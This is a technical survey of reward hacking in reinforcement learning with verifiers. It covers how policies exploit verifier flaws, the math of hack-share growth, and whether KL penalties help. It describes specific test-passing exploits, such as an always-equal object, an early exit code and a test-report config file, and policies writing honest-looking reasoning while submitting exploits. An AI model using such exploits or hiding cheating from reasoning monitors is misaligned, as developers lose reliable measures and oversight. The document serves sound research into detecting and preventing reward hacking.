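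Systematic false positives were much worse. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the policy soon began almost every response with it and earned the reward whether or not its sum was right. All the responses in a group then had the same reward, so learning stopped, though the policy kept the arithmetic it had already learned. When the trigger was "python", training rewarded the policy for writing a program and making up its output instead of doing the calculation.

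To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage with the exact verifier and average it over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these responses are correct more often than others. They then trained one OLMo policy for each of 51 three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

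| Trigger | Responses containing it at the start (%) | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1 | 0.27 | 68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1 | 0.21 | 72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8 | −0.13 | 2 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9 | −0.14 | 89 |

Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt instead of answering. The trigger "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and it disappeared as correct answers became more common. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's flaw involving that word had no effect on it.

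The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policy's final accuracy was lower. The one-sided rule probably pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently. Consistency also mattered for the word "python", which the policy stopped exploiting when the verifier accepted it only half the time.

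These flaws are artificial, but OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern, and so have some real judges. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained against a judge that accepts reasoning openers ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Against another judge, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty responses. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, held-out reward peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best held-out reward was 0.871. They did only one training run with each judge.

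### When does the hack share grow?

Accepted errors and correct answers earn the same reward, so it isn't obvious why one should gain on the other. Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. They divide responses into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). Let $s_G$ be the gradient of the log-probability of all correct responses together, and define $s_H$ and $s_N$ in the same way. With pass rate $p$ and hack share $q$, the gradient of the pass rate is

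$$g = p(1-p)\big[(s_G - s_N) + q\,(s_H - s_G)\big].$$

The hack share grows if a step along $g$ raises the log-probability of accepted errors more than that of correct responses. This happens when the inner product of $s_H - s_G$ and $g$ is positive:

$$\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0.$$

Hack bias arises because accepted errors contribute to the gradient. It is never negative, and it increases with the hack share. Leakage depends on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. Suppose rejected programs tend to be long, correct ones shorter, and accepted errors shortest. Rewarding correct programs then teaches the policy to write shorter programs, which favours accepted errors over correct programs, so leakage is positive.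 If correct programs were the shortest, learning to write shorter programs would favour them over accepted errors, and leakage would be negative.

For example, if a policy has two parameters, with $s_G - s_N = (3, -1)$ and $s_H - s_G = (0, 2)$, leakage is −2 and hack bias is $4q$. Their sum is $4q - 2$, so the hack share $q$ shrinks if it is below one half and grows if it is above. As the share grows, the hack bias increases, which can make the share grow faster, although the gradients also change as the policy learns.

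A growing hack share lowers correctness only if its effect outweighs that of the rising pass rate. In simulations with small policies, correctness rose throughout training when the hack share started at 0.1, rose and then fell when the share started at 0.3, and fell throughout when the share started at 0.5.

Moya and colleagues then tested GRPO on Qwen2-0.5B. The policy had to replace each of six digits with two digits, using a lookup table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake before them, so the verifier accepted a copied hint even though it was wrong. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses with no KL penalty. The table gives averages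 over five runs on test prompts.

| | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 69.5 | 99.4 |
| Correct responses | 30.5 | 2.2 |
| Hack share | 56.2 | 97.8 |

All five runs changed in the same direction, as did five runs from a second mixture. This is reward hacking in the full sense. At the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective, each prompt's hack share would not have changed.

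The setting makes amplification more likely, though, because more than half of the accepted responses were hacks from the start and copying a hint is easier than making six replacements. The second mixture changed the model's gradients as well as its starting hack share, so comparing the two mixtures doesn't isolate the effect of the starting share. The test shows that ordinary GRPO can produce the predicted outcome within 320 responses, but it doesn't measure leakage or hack bias in a language model.

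### Errors that many prompts share

Li and colleagues look at how training on one prompt affects an error on another. When prompts share parameters, an update that makes a wrong answer more probable on one prompt can also make it more probable elsewhere. Suppose the wrong answer is equally probable on every prompt, and all prompts have pass rate $V$. On a prompt where the verifier accepts the answer, its advantage is $1-V$. On a prompt where the verifier rejects it, the advantage is $-V$. If the verifier accepts it on a fraction $u$ of prompts, the average push is

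$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

Training pushes the error up if the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts it, $u$, exceeds the pass rate, $V$. With $u = 0.75$ and $V = 0.5$, the push is $u - V = +0.25$. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, the push is −0.15, so training can amplify an error early and suppress it later. The formula does not include the verifier's overall false-positive rate. In a real model, each prompt's weight depends on how probable the error is there and how strongly its updates carry over to other prompts. Li and colleagues found that other influences between prompts were about as large, so the formula only suggests a direction.

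An experiment tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems, one for each ordered pair of digits from 2 to 9. The policy was a transformer with 101,706 parameters. Its answers were two-digit strings, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The accepted wrong answer was different for every prompt in one condition and the same for all 64 in another, but the false-positive rate was the same in both. The starting model had an accuracy of 44.1% and a hack share of 0.128.

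After training, the hack share averaged 0.025 with separate errors and 0.160 with a shared one, and accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%. The higher figure depends heavily on one of the ten runs, which ended at 0.56. The median was 0.11, below the starting value, so at this learning rate a shared error mostly escaped suppression without being amplified. Other training setups gave clearer results:

| Training setup | Change in hack share, separate errors | Change in hack share, shared error |
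|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Exact gradients, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |

At still higher learning rates, even separate errors grew in all ten runs. The hack share was higher for widely shared errors than for separate ones at every learning rate where training converged, but whether it rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate.

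Li and colleagues checked that shared parameters caused the difference by giving each prompt its own copy of the network. The effect of sharing an error then disappeared. With the same wrong answer on all prompts, the hack share fell by 0.090 and accuracy reached 95.9%.

A KL penalty weakened the effect in both directions. With separate errors, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 prevented training from suppressing the errors, so the hack share returned to its starting level and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

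The researchers then gave the verifier both kinds of error and compared two repairs, each of which removed 64 wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Removing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the separate errors led to 90.9%. At three times the learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The policy's pass rate was at least 97% in every case, so it could not be used to tell which repair was better.

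### How far do these results reconcile the two accounts?

The distinction between random and systematic errors explains much of the disagreement. The policy can't learn to trigger Rad and colleagues' noise or the artificial noise in Plesner and colleagues' study. Egashira and colleagues changed only the verifier and found that one kind of error slowed learning while the other caused collapse.

It is less clear which systematic errors grow. Li and colleagues suggest that results still conflict because more prompts share some errors than others. The gaps in Zhang's test suites differ from task to task, whereas a policy in Countdown-Code can rewrite the test on any task, and the "python" trigger works on every prompt. But an error doesn't always grow when the verifier accepts it on every prompt, since six of the eight off-the-shelf models trained in Countdown-Code never took up the exploit.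 Zhang's result doesn't fit perfectly either, because the accepted errors stayed about as common as before. Going by the multiplication experiment, they should have become less common.

Li and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't support more than that. They planted the errors in a tiny model, and each error was a fixed pair of digits. In a language model, a shared error is more likely to be a strategy worded differently on each prompt, and updates may not carry over between prompts in the same way. Nobody has yet measured this for a real verifier, but Li and colleagues suggest starting with Zhang's published responses.

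## Does a KL penalty reduce reward hacking in practice?

Experiments with planted exploits suggest that a KL penalty of the usual size slows reward hacking but does not prevent it. In some of these experiments, the penalty also made hacking harder to notice because the policy's written reasoning stopped mentioning the exploit. Developers adopted the penalty to deal with the errors of learned reward models, which differ from the errors of the programs used as verifiers.

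### Why developers penalise divergence

A reward model learns from comparisons of a language model's responses, and it scores similar responses fairly reliably. As training moves the policy towards other kinds of response, the scores become less trustworthy, and the policy gradient favours responses whose scores are too high. A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the kinds of response that the reward model can still score reliably.

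Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before this goes wrong. People's judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. Its "gold" score counted as the truth, and it labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell. For policies trained with PPO, it followed

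$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and returns to its starting level at 148. The second divergence is about 7.4 times the first, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, which supports the idea that each reward model has a distance beyond which it stops being useful.

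Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, so they compare its effect to stopping training early. The penalty also raised the smaller reward model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between measured and true reward. They therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

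If the penalty works like early stopping, a developer has to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this point to the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $f$ of the responses is relevant to any one prompt. A policy with divergence $K$ that learns from $M$ comparisons can then gain at most

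$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2fM)\}}.$$

With 300,000 comparisons and $f = 0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, so divergence beyond 8.7 no longer raises the limit. Ten times as much data raises that threshold only to 11.0. The square-root-logarithmic form fitted the researchers' experiments with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, and the researchers selected or reweighted the reference model's responses instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning.

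The same divergence can mean different things under different methods. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of only about 5.9. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ for both the improvement and the later decline. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise, because a small, targeted change to a policy can greatly alter its behaviour, and a large change can have no effect on the reward.

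### Does the reason apply to a program?

A program that compares an answer with 0.5 has no training data, so it is as reliable on a response in Chinese or an unusual proof as on a routine one, provided that it can extract the answer. It has nothing that corresponds to $M$, and its errors need not become more common as the policy moves away from the reference model.

A weaker version of this argument may still hold. Developers write verifiers with ordinary attempts in mind, not unusual exploits such as ending the program before the tests run. If the reference model almost never produces such exploits, staying close to it keeps them rare. But the reference model also almost never produces correct solutions to hard problems, which training is meant to find. If a correct solution and an exploit were equally rare at the start, the penalty discourages both equally.

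Some errors that the verifier accepts, such as ordinary bugs that a short test suite misses, are already common in the reference model's output. A KL penalty does little to prevent these because it keeps the policy close to that model.

The original reason for a KL penalty does apply when the verifier is a language model, because a learned judge can become less reliable on unfamiliar text. But if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, like those Kwa and colleagues studied, the policy can hack the reward despite the penalty unless the reward is bounded.

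### Slowing, capping and preventing

A penalty could make an exploit spread more slowly, limit how common it finally becomes, or stop it from spreading at all. A small example shows how the first two are related. Suppose an exploit earns a reward of $\alpha$ and every other response earns 0. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of using the exploit. Let $q$ be the current probability of the exploit and $g$ the rise in its log-odds since the start of training. The gradient of the penalised objective is then

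$$q(1-q)\,(\alpha - \beta g).$$

Without a penalty, the second factor would be $\alpha$. The penalty therefore slows learning by the fraction $\beta g/\alpha$, and growth stops once $g$ reaches $\alpha/\beta$. The table applies this to an exploit with a reward of 1 that the reference model uses once in 1,000 responses.

| $\beta$ | Speed when half of responses use the exploit, relative to no penalty | Final share of responses using it |
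|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 86% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 96% |
| 0.2 | Never gets that far | 13% |
| 0.5 | Never gets that far | 0.7% |

The two smaller values of $\beta$ only slow the exploit's spread, while the two larger ones limit how common it becomes. The exploit still grows at every value, and even at $\beta = 0.5$ it ends up seven times as common as it was. If training ended before a slowed exploit had spread, a developer would see little hacking.

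The same figures apply to a correct solution that the reference model finds once in 1,000 attempts, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the policy would hardly learn that solution either.

### The Tülu 3 sweeps

The Tülu 3 team trained separate policies on GSM8K, on MATH and on instructions with checkable constraints, trying $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. In further tests on GSM8K, they tried 0.005 and 0.001. The reward for an accepted response was 10, so the largest of these values corresponds to only 0.01 on the scale of the table above.

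Lower values of $\beta$ let the policy diverge further, but this did not necessarily bring a higher reward on the two mathematics sets. Average scores across the team's benchmarks usually fell as the divergence grew, which the team describes as over-optimisation. The one exception was the comparison of the verifier's reward alone with a reward that also included a reward model's score, where the run with the largest divergence had the highest average.

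The average score can fall without the policy exploiting the verifier. A policy trained only on school mathematics could get better at mathematics and worse at everything else, even if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. Most of the evidence from these sweeps is therefore about forgetting. Some of the 8-billion-parameter runs fit this explanation. They reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

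The instruction prompts, whose verifiers check only the constraints, provide more direct evidence of hacking. The team found that in some runs with high divergence, the policy satisfied the verifier with text that had no meaningful content. They printed examples from a run with $\beta = 0.01$ and, for comparison, responses from a run with $\beta = 0.1$ to requests about the length of a pen. Most of the responses from the second run are sensible, but when the prompt asked for five paragraphs separated by dividers, the policy wrote only the labels "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5", with nothing about the pen. The stronger penalty seems to have made such responses less extreme without eliminating them, although we can't tell from a few selected examples how common they were.

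The final run of the 70-billion-parameter model is harder to interpret, because the paper gives its $\beta$ as 0.07 in a table and 0.7 in the text. The model's KL divergence stayed well below 1 throughout training. The team thinks this was probably due to the lower learning rate. In earlier trials with a higher learning rate, the divergence sometimes shot up at the start and average scores dropped. If $\beta$ was 0.7, the stronger penalty might also help explain the low divergence.

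Other choices also affected how far the policy moved. At the same $\beta$, a policy that started from a weaker model diverged more to reach the same reward. The team also tested the policy at intervals and released a checkpoint from before the end of training, which is early stopping. The good condition of the released models therefore can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Planted exploits in programming tasks

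Testing whether a KL penalty reduces reward hacking requires a task in which researchers can recognise every exploit. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports such experiments from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The experiments repeat Anthropic's study of models that learn to cheat, using open models and openly available tasks and tools.

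The policies had to solve competitive programming problems, and the researchers left three ways to cheat:

- The program can return an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison with an expected output succeeds.
- It can exit with a code that signals success before the tests run.
- It can add a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

The prompt described these exploits and asked the policy not to use them. A response earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for formatting its reasoning correctly. The researchers removed the easier problems, so cheating was by far the easiest way to earn the 4 points.

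They used DAPO with a KL term in the loss to train two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. They trained each model with $\beta$ at 0, 0.005 and 0.02. In a separate sweep that varied how the exploits were described, they also trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with $\beta = 0.1$.

All four models learned to hack at most values of $\beta$. One run of the larger Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped, and the researchers had trouble getting the largest GPT-OSS model to hack consistently. In the sweep, models hacked sooner and more reliably at lower values of $\beta$. For the smaller Olmo model, hacking rates with $\beta = 0.02$ were similar to those with no penalty. The penalty slowed hacking in these experiments, but there is little sign that it capped the hacking rate.

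We have no theoretical reason to expect a cap at these values. DAPO divides the reward by its standard deviation within the group, so a pass scores at least two units higher than a failure. Under an exact KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of passing would then be at least $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, times the starting odds. The KL term in these runs was not an exact penalty, but that factor is so large that the difference is unlikely to matter. A cap would have required a much larger $\beta$, which would also have stopped the policy from learning the few real solutions to problems this hard.

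Golechha and colleagues list several limits of their work. The three exploits were fixed and worked on every problem, so the policies could easily memorise them. The models had at most 120 billion parameters, and the training skipped stages that commercial developers use. The prompts also told the policies about the exploits, so the policies did not have to find them. A penalty might matter more if they did, because an exploit would be rare at first and a delay in learning it could last beyond the end of the training run.

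### Hacking behind honest-looking reasoning

Golechha and colleagues happened to notice that policies trained with a KL penalty ($\beta = 0.02$) often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem and then submitted an exploit. Without the penalty, the reasoning more often described the exploit. Each comparison used only one run with the penalty and one without, and the researchers did not claim that the penalty caused the difference.

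In June 2026, the same researchers at UK AISI published a follow-up with more runs. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model three times with the penalty and three times without, and its reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In one pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

Their explanation is that the penalty pushes plans to cheat out of the reasoning, because it applies to the reasoning as well as the code and the reference model seldom writes such plans. If the policy can produce the exploit without writing out a plan, the plan earns no extra reward to offset the penalty. The exploit survives because it earns the reward. In support of this, the reasoning stayed much closer to the reference model in runs with unfaithful reasoning than in a run where the researchers rewarded faithfulness.

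The placement of the penalty may contribute to the effect. Suppose the reference model starts with an honest plan 99% of the time and a plan to cheat 0.1% of the time. It writes the exploit after half of the plans to cheat, but after only one in 100,000 honest plans. For a policy that always cheats, the smallest possible KL divergence is then $\log 2{,}000 = 7.6$ if it states its plan to cheat and $\log 101{,}000 = 11.5$ if it writes an honest plan first. A penalty in the reward covers the whole response, so it would favour stating the plan to cheat in this example. A KL term in the loss does not account for how one token affects later divergence, so it pulls the reasoning towards an honest plan even though the exploit then diverges more. If this is right, a policy trained with the penalty in the reward might hide its cheating less. The AISI experiments did not compare the two placements.

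The researchers tested two remedies for unfaithful reasoning. Applying the KL penalty only to the code, not the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward when a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful made almost all of it faithful, while a successful hack still earned 4. Neither remedy targeted the hacking itself, and the second is also risky because the policy could learn to satisfy the judge instead of reasoning openly.

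This side effect matters because developers often use a second model to check the policy's reasoning for signs of cheating. In these runs, a penalty that made up only 2–3% of the loss removed many of those signs. In the follow-up, however, models that hacked with faithful reasoning misbehaved about three times as often in tests of wider misalignment. The researchers suggest that a model that reasons openly about cheating may absorb the behaviour more deeply. Misalignment may also be harder to detect in a model that doesn't reason openly, as they warned in their first report.

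UK AISI calls the investigation preliminary, and it is unclear how far its results apply to commercial training. The effect occurs only when the model can carry out an exploit without written reasoning. This may be common, because three models the researchers tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, could almost always come up with known exploits in several test environments without reasoning first. But leading developers do not say whether they use a KL penalty, and they may already have removed such simple exploits.

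### What the penalty can guarantee

Moya and colleagues prove a limit on how far a penalised policy can move. Suppose training starts from the reference model with a pass rate of $p_0$ and follows the exact gradient of the pass rate minus $\beta K$, where $K$ is the KL divergence averaged over prompts. This objective starts at $p_0$ and never falls during training. At any later time with pass rate $p$, therefore,

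$$p - \beta K \ge p_0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K \le \frac{p - p_0}{\beta} \le \frac{1 - p_0}{\beta}.$$

Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in the probability of an accepted error to $\sqrt{K/2}$, as it does for correct answers.

At ordinary values of $\beta$, the guarantee rules nothing out. If the pass rate starts at 0.6 and $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence $K$ can reach 4, and the bound on the change in the probability of an accepted error is 1.41, although a probability can change by at most 1. To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points, $K$ must stay below 0.02, which requires $\beta = 20$. If every prompt starts with the same pass rate, the best policy under that penalty passes only 61% of the time, so the penalty prevents almost all the improvement that training could have achieved.

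The bound also doesn't indicate whether the policy moves toward correct or wrong responses. Suppose the verifier accepts two responses to a prompt, one correct and one wrong, and rejects all others. The reference model gives each of the two a probability of 0.5. If the policy has reached 0.9 for the correct one, the verifier's reward doesn't push it either way, because both responses pass. The KL penalty pulls the policy back to 0.5, which makes accepted errors more common. Moya and colleagues work through a similar case for a penalty on the ratio between two responses' probabilities.

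They argue the general case using a second task with the same prompt and verifier, in which the correct response is now wrong and the wrong one is correct. The rewards, the penalty and every update are identical in both tasks, so an update that reduces accepted errors in the first must reduce correct responses in the second. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help, because they are also identical in both tasks.

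This rules out a guarantee for all tasks, but a penalty can still work on a particular one. The developer needs some reason to trust the reference model. If that model rarely produces errors that the reward function accepts, a policy that stays very close to it will rarely produce them either. The reference model in Moya and colleagues' own language-model experiment did not meet this condition. About half of the accepted responses were errors before reinforcement learning began, and a penalty that held the policy exactly in place would have preserved them.

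### Penalising visited states instead

*Correlated Proxies*, the paper that defines reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, proposes measuring divergence by the states two policies visit rather than by how likely they are to choose each action. For example, when an agent runs a command that deletes the tests, that command is one unusual action among hundreds of ordinary ones, but every later step takes place in a state that the reference policy would almost never have reached.

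The change is smaller for a model that writes a single response. The state is then the prompt and the text so far, so the probabilities of the responses already determine which states the policy visits. A penalty on visited states still compares the policy with the reference policy and uses no information about which accepted responses are correct, so Moya and colleagues' argument about exchanging correct and wrong responses also applies to it.

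## What does the KL penalty cost, and why do many recipes drop it?

A KL penalty uses memory and computation, and it can slow or even stop learning. Many open recipes for reasoning models have left it out since early 2025. Teams that keep it often do so to keep long training runs stable, and some of them weaken it for mathematics or replace the reference model during training.

### The case for dropping it

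In RLHF, training should change how a model behaves without moving it far from the initial model. *DAPO* argues that this restriction is unnecessary for long reasoning, because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from the initial model anyway. The paper measures the effect of its other changes to GRPO one by one, but it does not include a run that tests the KL term.

Liu and colleagues left the penalty out of Dr. GRPO for a different reason. Unlike a learned reward model, a fixed rule doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model, so they see no need to stay close. (This argument does not cover exploits that the rule's designers failed to foresee.)

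Dropping the penalty also saves memory and computation, because the reference model has to compute a probability for every token of every response. At 2 bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Training the policy itself with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes, so the copy adds about an eighth to the memory needed. A large laboratory can usually spare that much, but a small one may not be able to. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics, was trained without the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit on the two H100 processors used.

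### What the comparisons found

Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and tested a KL term in the reward and in the loss. Training without either gave the best average score on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, and produced the longest responses. Leaving out the KL loss also worked better in a test on a Llama 3.1 model. A penalty in the reward normally has the correct gradient, so a faulty KL formula probably doesn't explain the whole result.

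The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a more severe case, in a 7-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length. The team trained it in two stages with a K3 penalty and $\beta = 0.001$. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference model was close to zero, and its AIME score hardly improved. In another run, the team set $\beta$ to zero for the second stage and avoided this problem, so they released models trained without a penalty.

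Even a $\beta$ of 0.001 can have a large effect if training moves the policy much further from the reference than the task requires. Raising the pass rate from 10% to 100% can take a divergence of only 2.3, so at the exact optimum this coefficient hardly limits the pass rate. But ordinary training also changes wording and style in ways that earn no reward, and these changes add up over a long response. If the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token, it totals 500 over a response of 10,000 tokens. With $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is then 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

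Recipes have done well both with and without a KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that SRPO and MiMo did well without a KL loss, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL also reported large gains with one. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of open models directly after pretraining, kept a KL term too. These recipes differ in so many other ways that we can learn little about the penalty from their scores.

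### Moving the reference model

If a fixed reference model holds the policy back, developers can replace it instead of dropping the penalty. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the divergence from the fixed reference model comes to dominate the objective. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same method and reports that the penalty kept entropy up more reliably than DAPO's changes or a higher sampling temperature did.

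The formula for the optimal policy shows what a reset does. With a reward of 1 or 0, one round of training to the exact optimum multiplies the odds of acceptance by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the result becomes the new reference model, the next round multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$ again. After $n$ rounds,

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{nR(y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for the original reference model with $\beta/n$. Suppose the reference model passes once in 1,000 attempts and $\beta = 0.2$. The pass rate can rise to 13% in the first round and 96% in the second. Each round limits only the drift since the last reset, so nothing limits the total drift.

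In theory, then, a developer could lower $\beta$ step by step instead of resetting the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ worked better than a fixed $\beta$, but resets worked better still. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round. But the test used a learned reward model. Staying in a region where the reward is reliable may matter less when a program computes the reward.

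A penalty on recent drift can also replace clipping. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) keeps the reference model fixed for a set number of updates and trains without PPO's clipping. Each token's weight includes the KL penalties of a limited number of later tokens. The algorithm caps those penalties, but a token that reaches the cap still affects the update, whereas ordinary clipping can remove its effect.

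*DeepSeek-V3.2* sets the strength of the KL penalty by domain. It reports that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics, but does not give the coefficients. The same training run includes general tasks that a language model grades, where the original reason for a penalty still applies.

### Does training forget without a penalty?

The Tülu 3 sweeps suggested that a KL penalty helps a model keep its other abilities, but later evidence suggests that reinforcement learning preserves much of them without one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO without a KL penalty with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming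 and following instructions. As GRPO improved the model on the new task, its older abilities stayed almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but weakened the older abilities much more, especially after training on mathematics.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test in which a network sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The network answers with a digit, and any even digit is a correct answer for an even one. They first trained it on digits and pictures of clothing, then on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In supervised training, the label for every even digit might be 0, which forces a large change in the network. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whatever correct answers the network already gives.

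In this test, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The best measure of change in the network's weights reached only 0.58. Supervised training on labels chosen to be correct and as close as possible to the network's original answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. For the language models, the divergence predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

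A further comparison on the chemistry questions showed that the main reason for the reduced forgetting was on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just written. REINFORCE trained only on correct responses forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method trained on both right and wrong answers written in advance behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient with a binary reward converges to the always-accepted policy closest to the starting model, which is the same policy that a very weak KL penalty selects. But the proof treats training as a sequence of exact fits to the accepted responses, within a convex family of policies, and language models are not trained this way. Li and colleagues showed that ordinary gradient steps favour the accepted responses that are already most common. The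 experimental result is stronger evidence than the theorem, although it covers only moderate-sized models and no asynchronous training.

On-policy sampling may also matter less in other settings. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities, and found that the learning rate affected forgetting more than who wrote the training text. The two findings are compatible because in distillation the target comes from the teacher, whoever wrote the text. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that a model fine-tuned on a GRPO-trained model's outputs forgot no more than the GRPO-trained model did.

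Large runs without a KL penalty show only a little forgetting. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 32-billion-parameter model that its developers trained without a KL loss, first for 750 steps and later for 2,300. The extra steps raised its score on the 2025 AIME from 72.5% to 78.1% and its score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, from 47.6% to 68.1%. Most other scores barely changed, but AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation, fell from 74.2% to 69.1%. Performance was still improving when the developers ran out of computing power, so a long run doesn't always need a penalty to keep improving.

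Forgetting can build up when training has several stages. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes GRPO without the KL term and gives no reason for the change. *GLM-5* (2026) says its developers removed the term to speed up improvement, and warns that successive stages can wear away abilities from earlier ones. The developers therefore added a last stage in which the final checkpoints from earlier stages act as teachers. Each token's advantage in that stage is

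$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This is the negative of K1, with the teacher as the reference model. GLM-5's reasoning training therefore uses no KL penalty, but its final stage uses one as the only reward.

### What published recipes do

The table lists recipes in order of publication, including two not yet discussed. *UloRL* (2025) trains models to write very long outputs, and *SPELL* (2025) trains them to work with long documents.

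| Recipe | $\beta$ | Estimator | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 0.001 | K3 | – |
| *DAPO*, March 2025 | 0 | – | Long reasoning moves far from the starting model |
| Dr. GRPO, March 2025 | 0 | – | A rule stays accurate; saves memory and computation |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, March 2025 | 0 | – | Better scores, faster training, less tuning |
| Skywork-OR1, May 2025 | 0 | – | The penalty stopped progress |
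| *Scaling Up RL*, July 2025 | Above 0, with resets | K3 | Stability and entropy |
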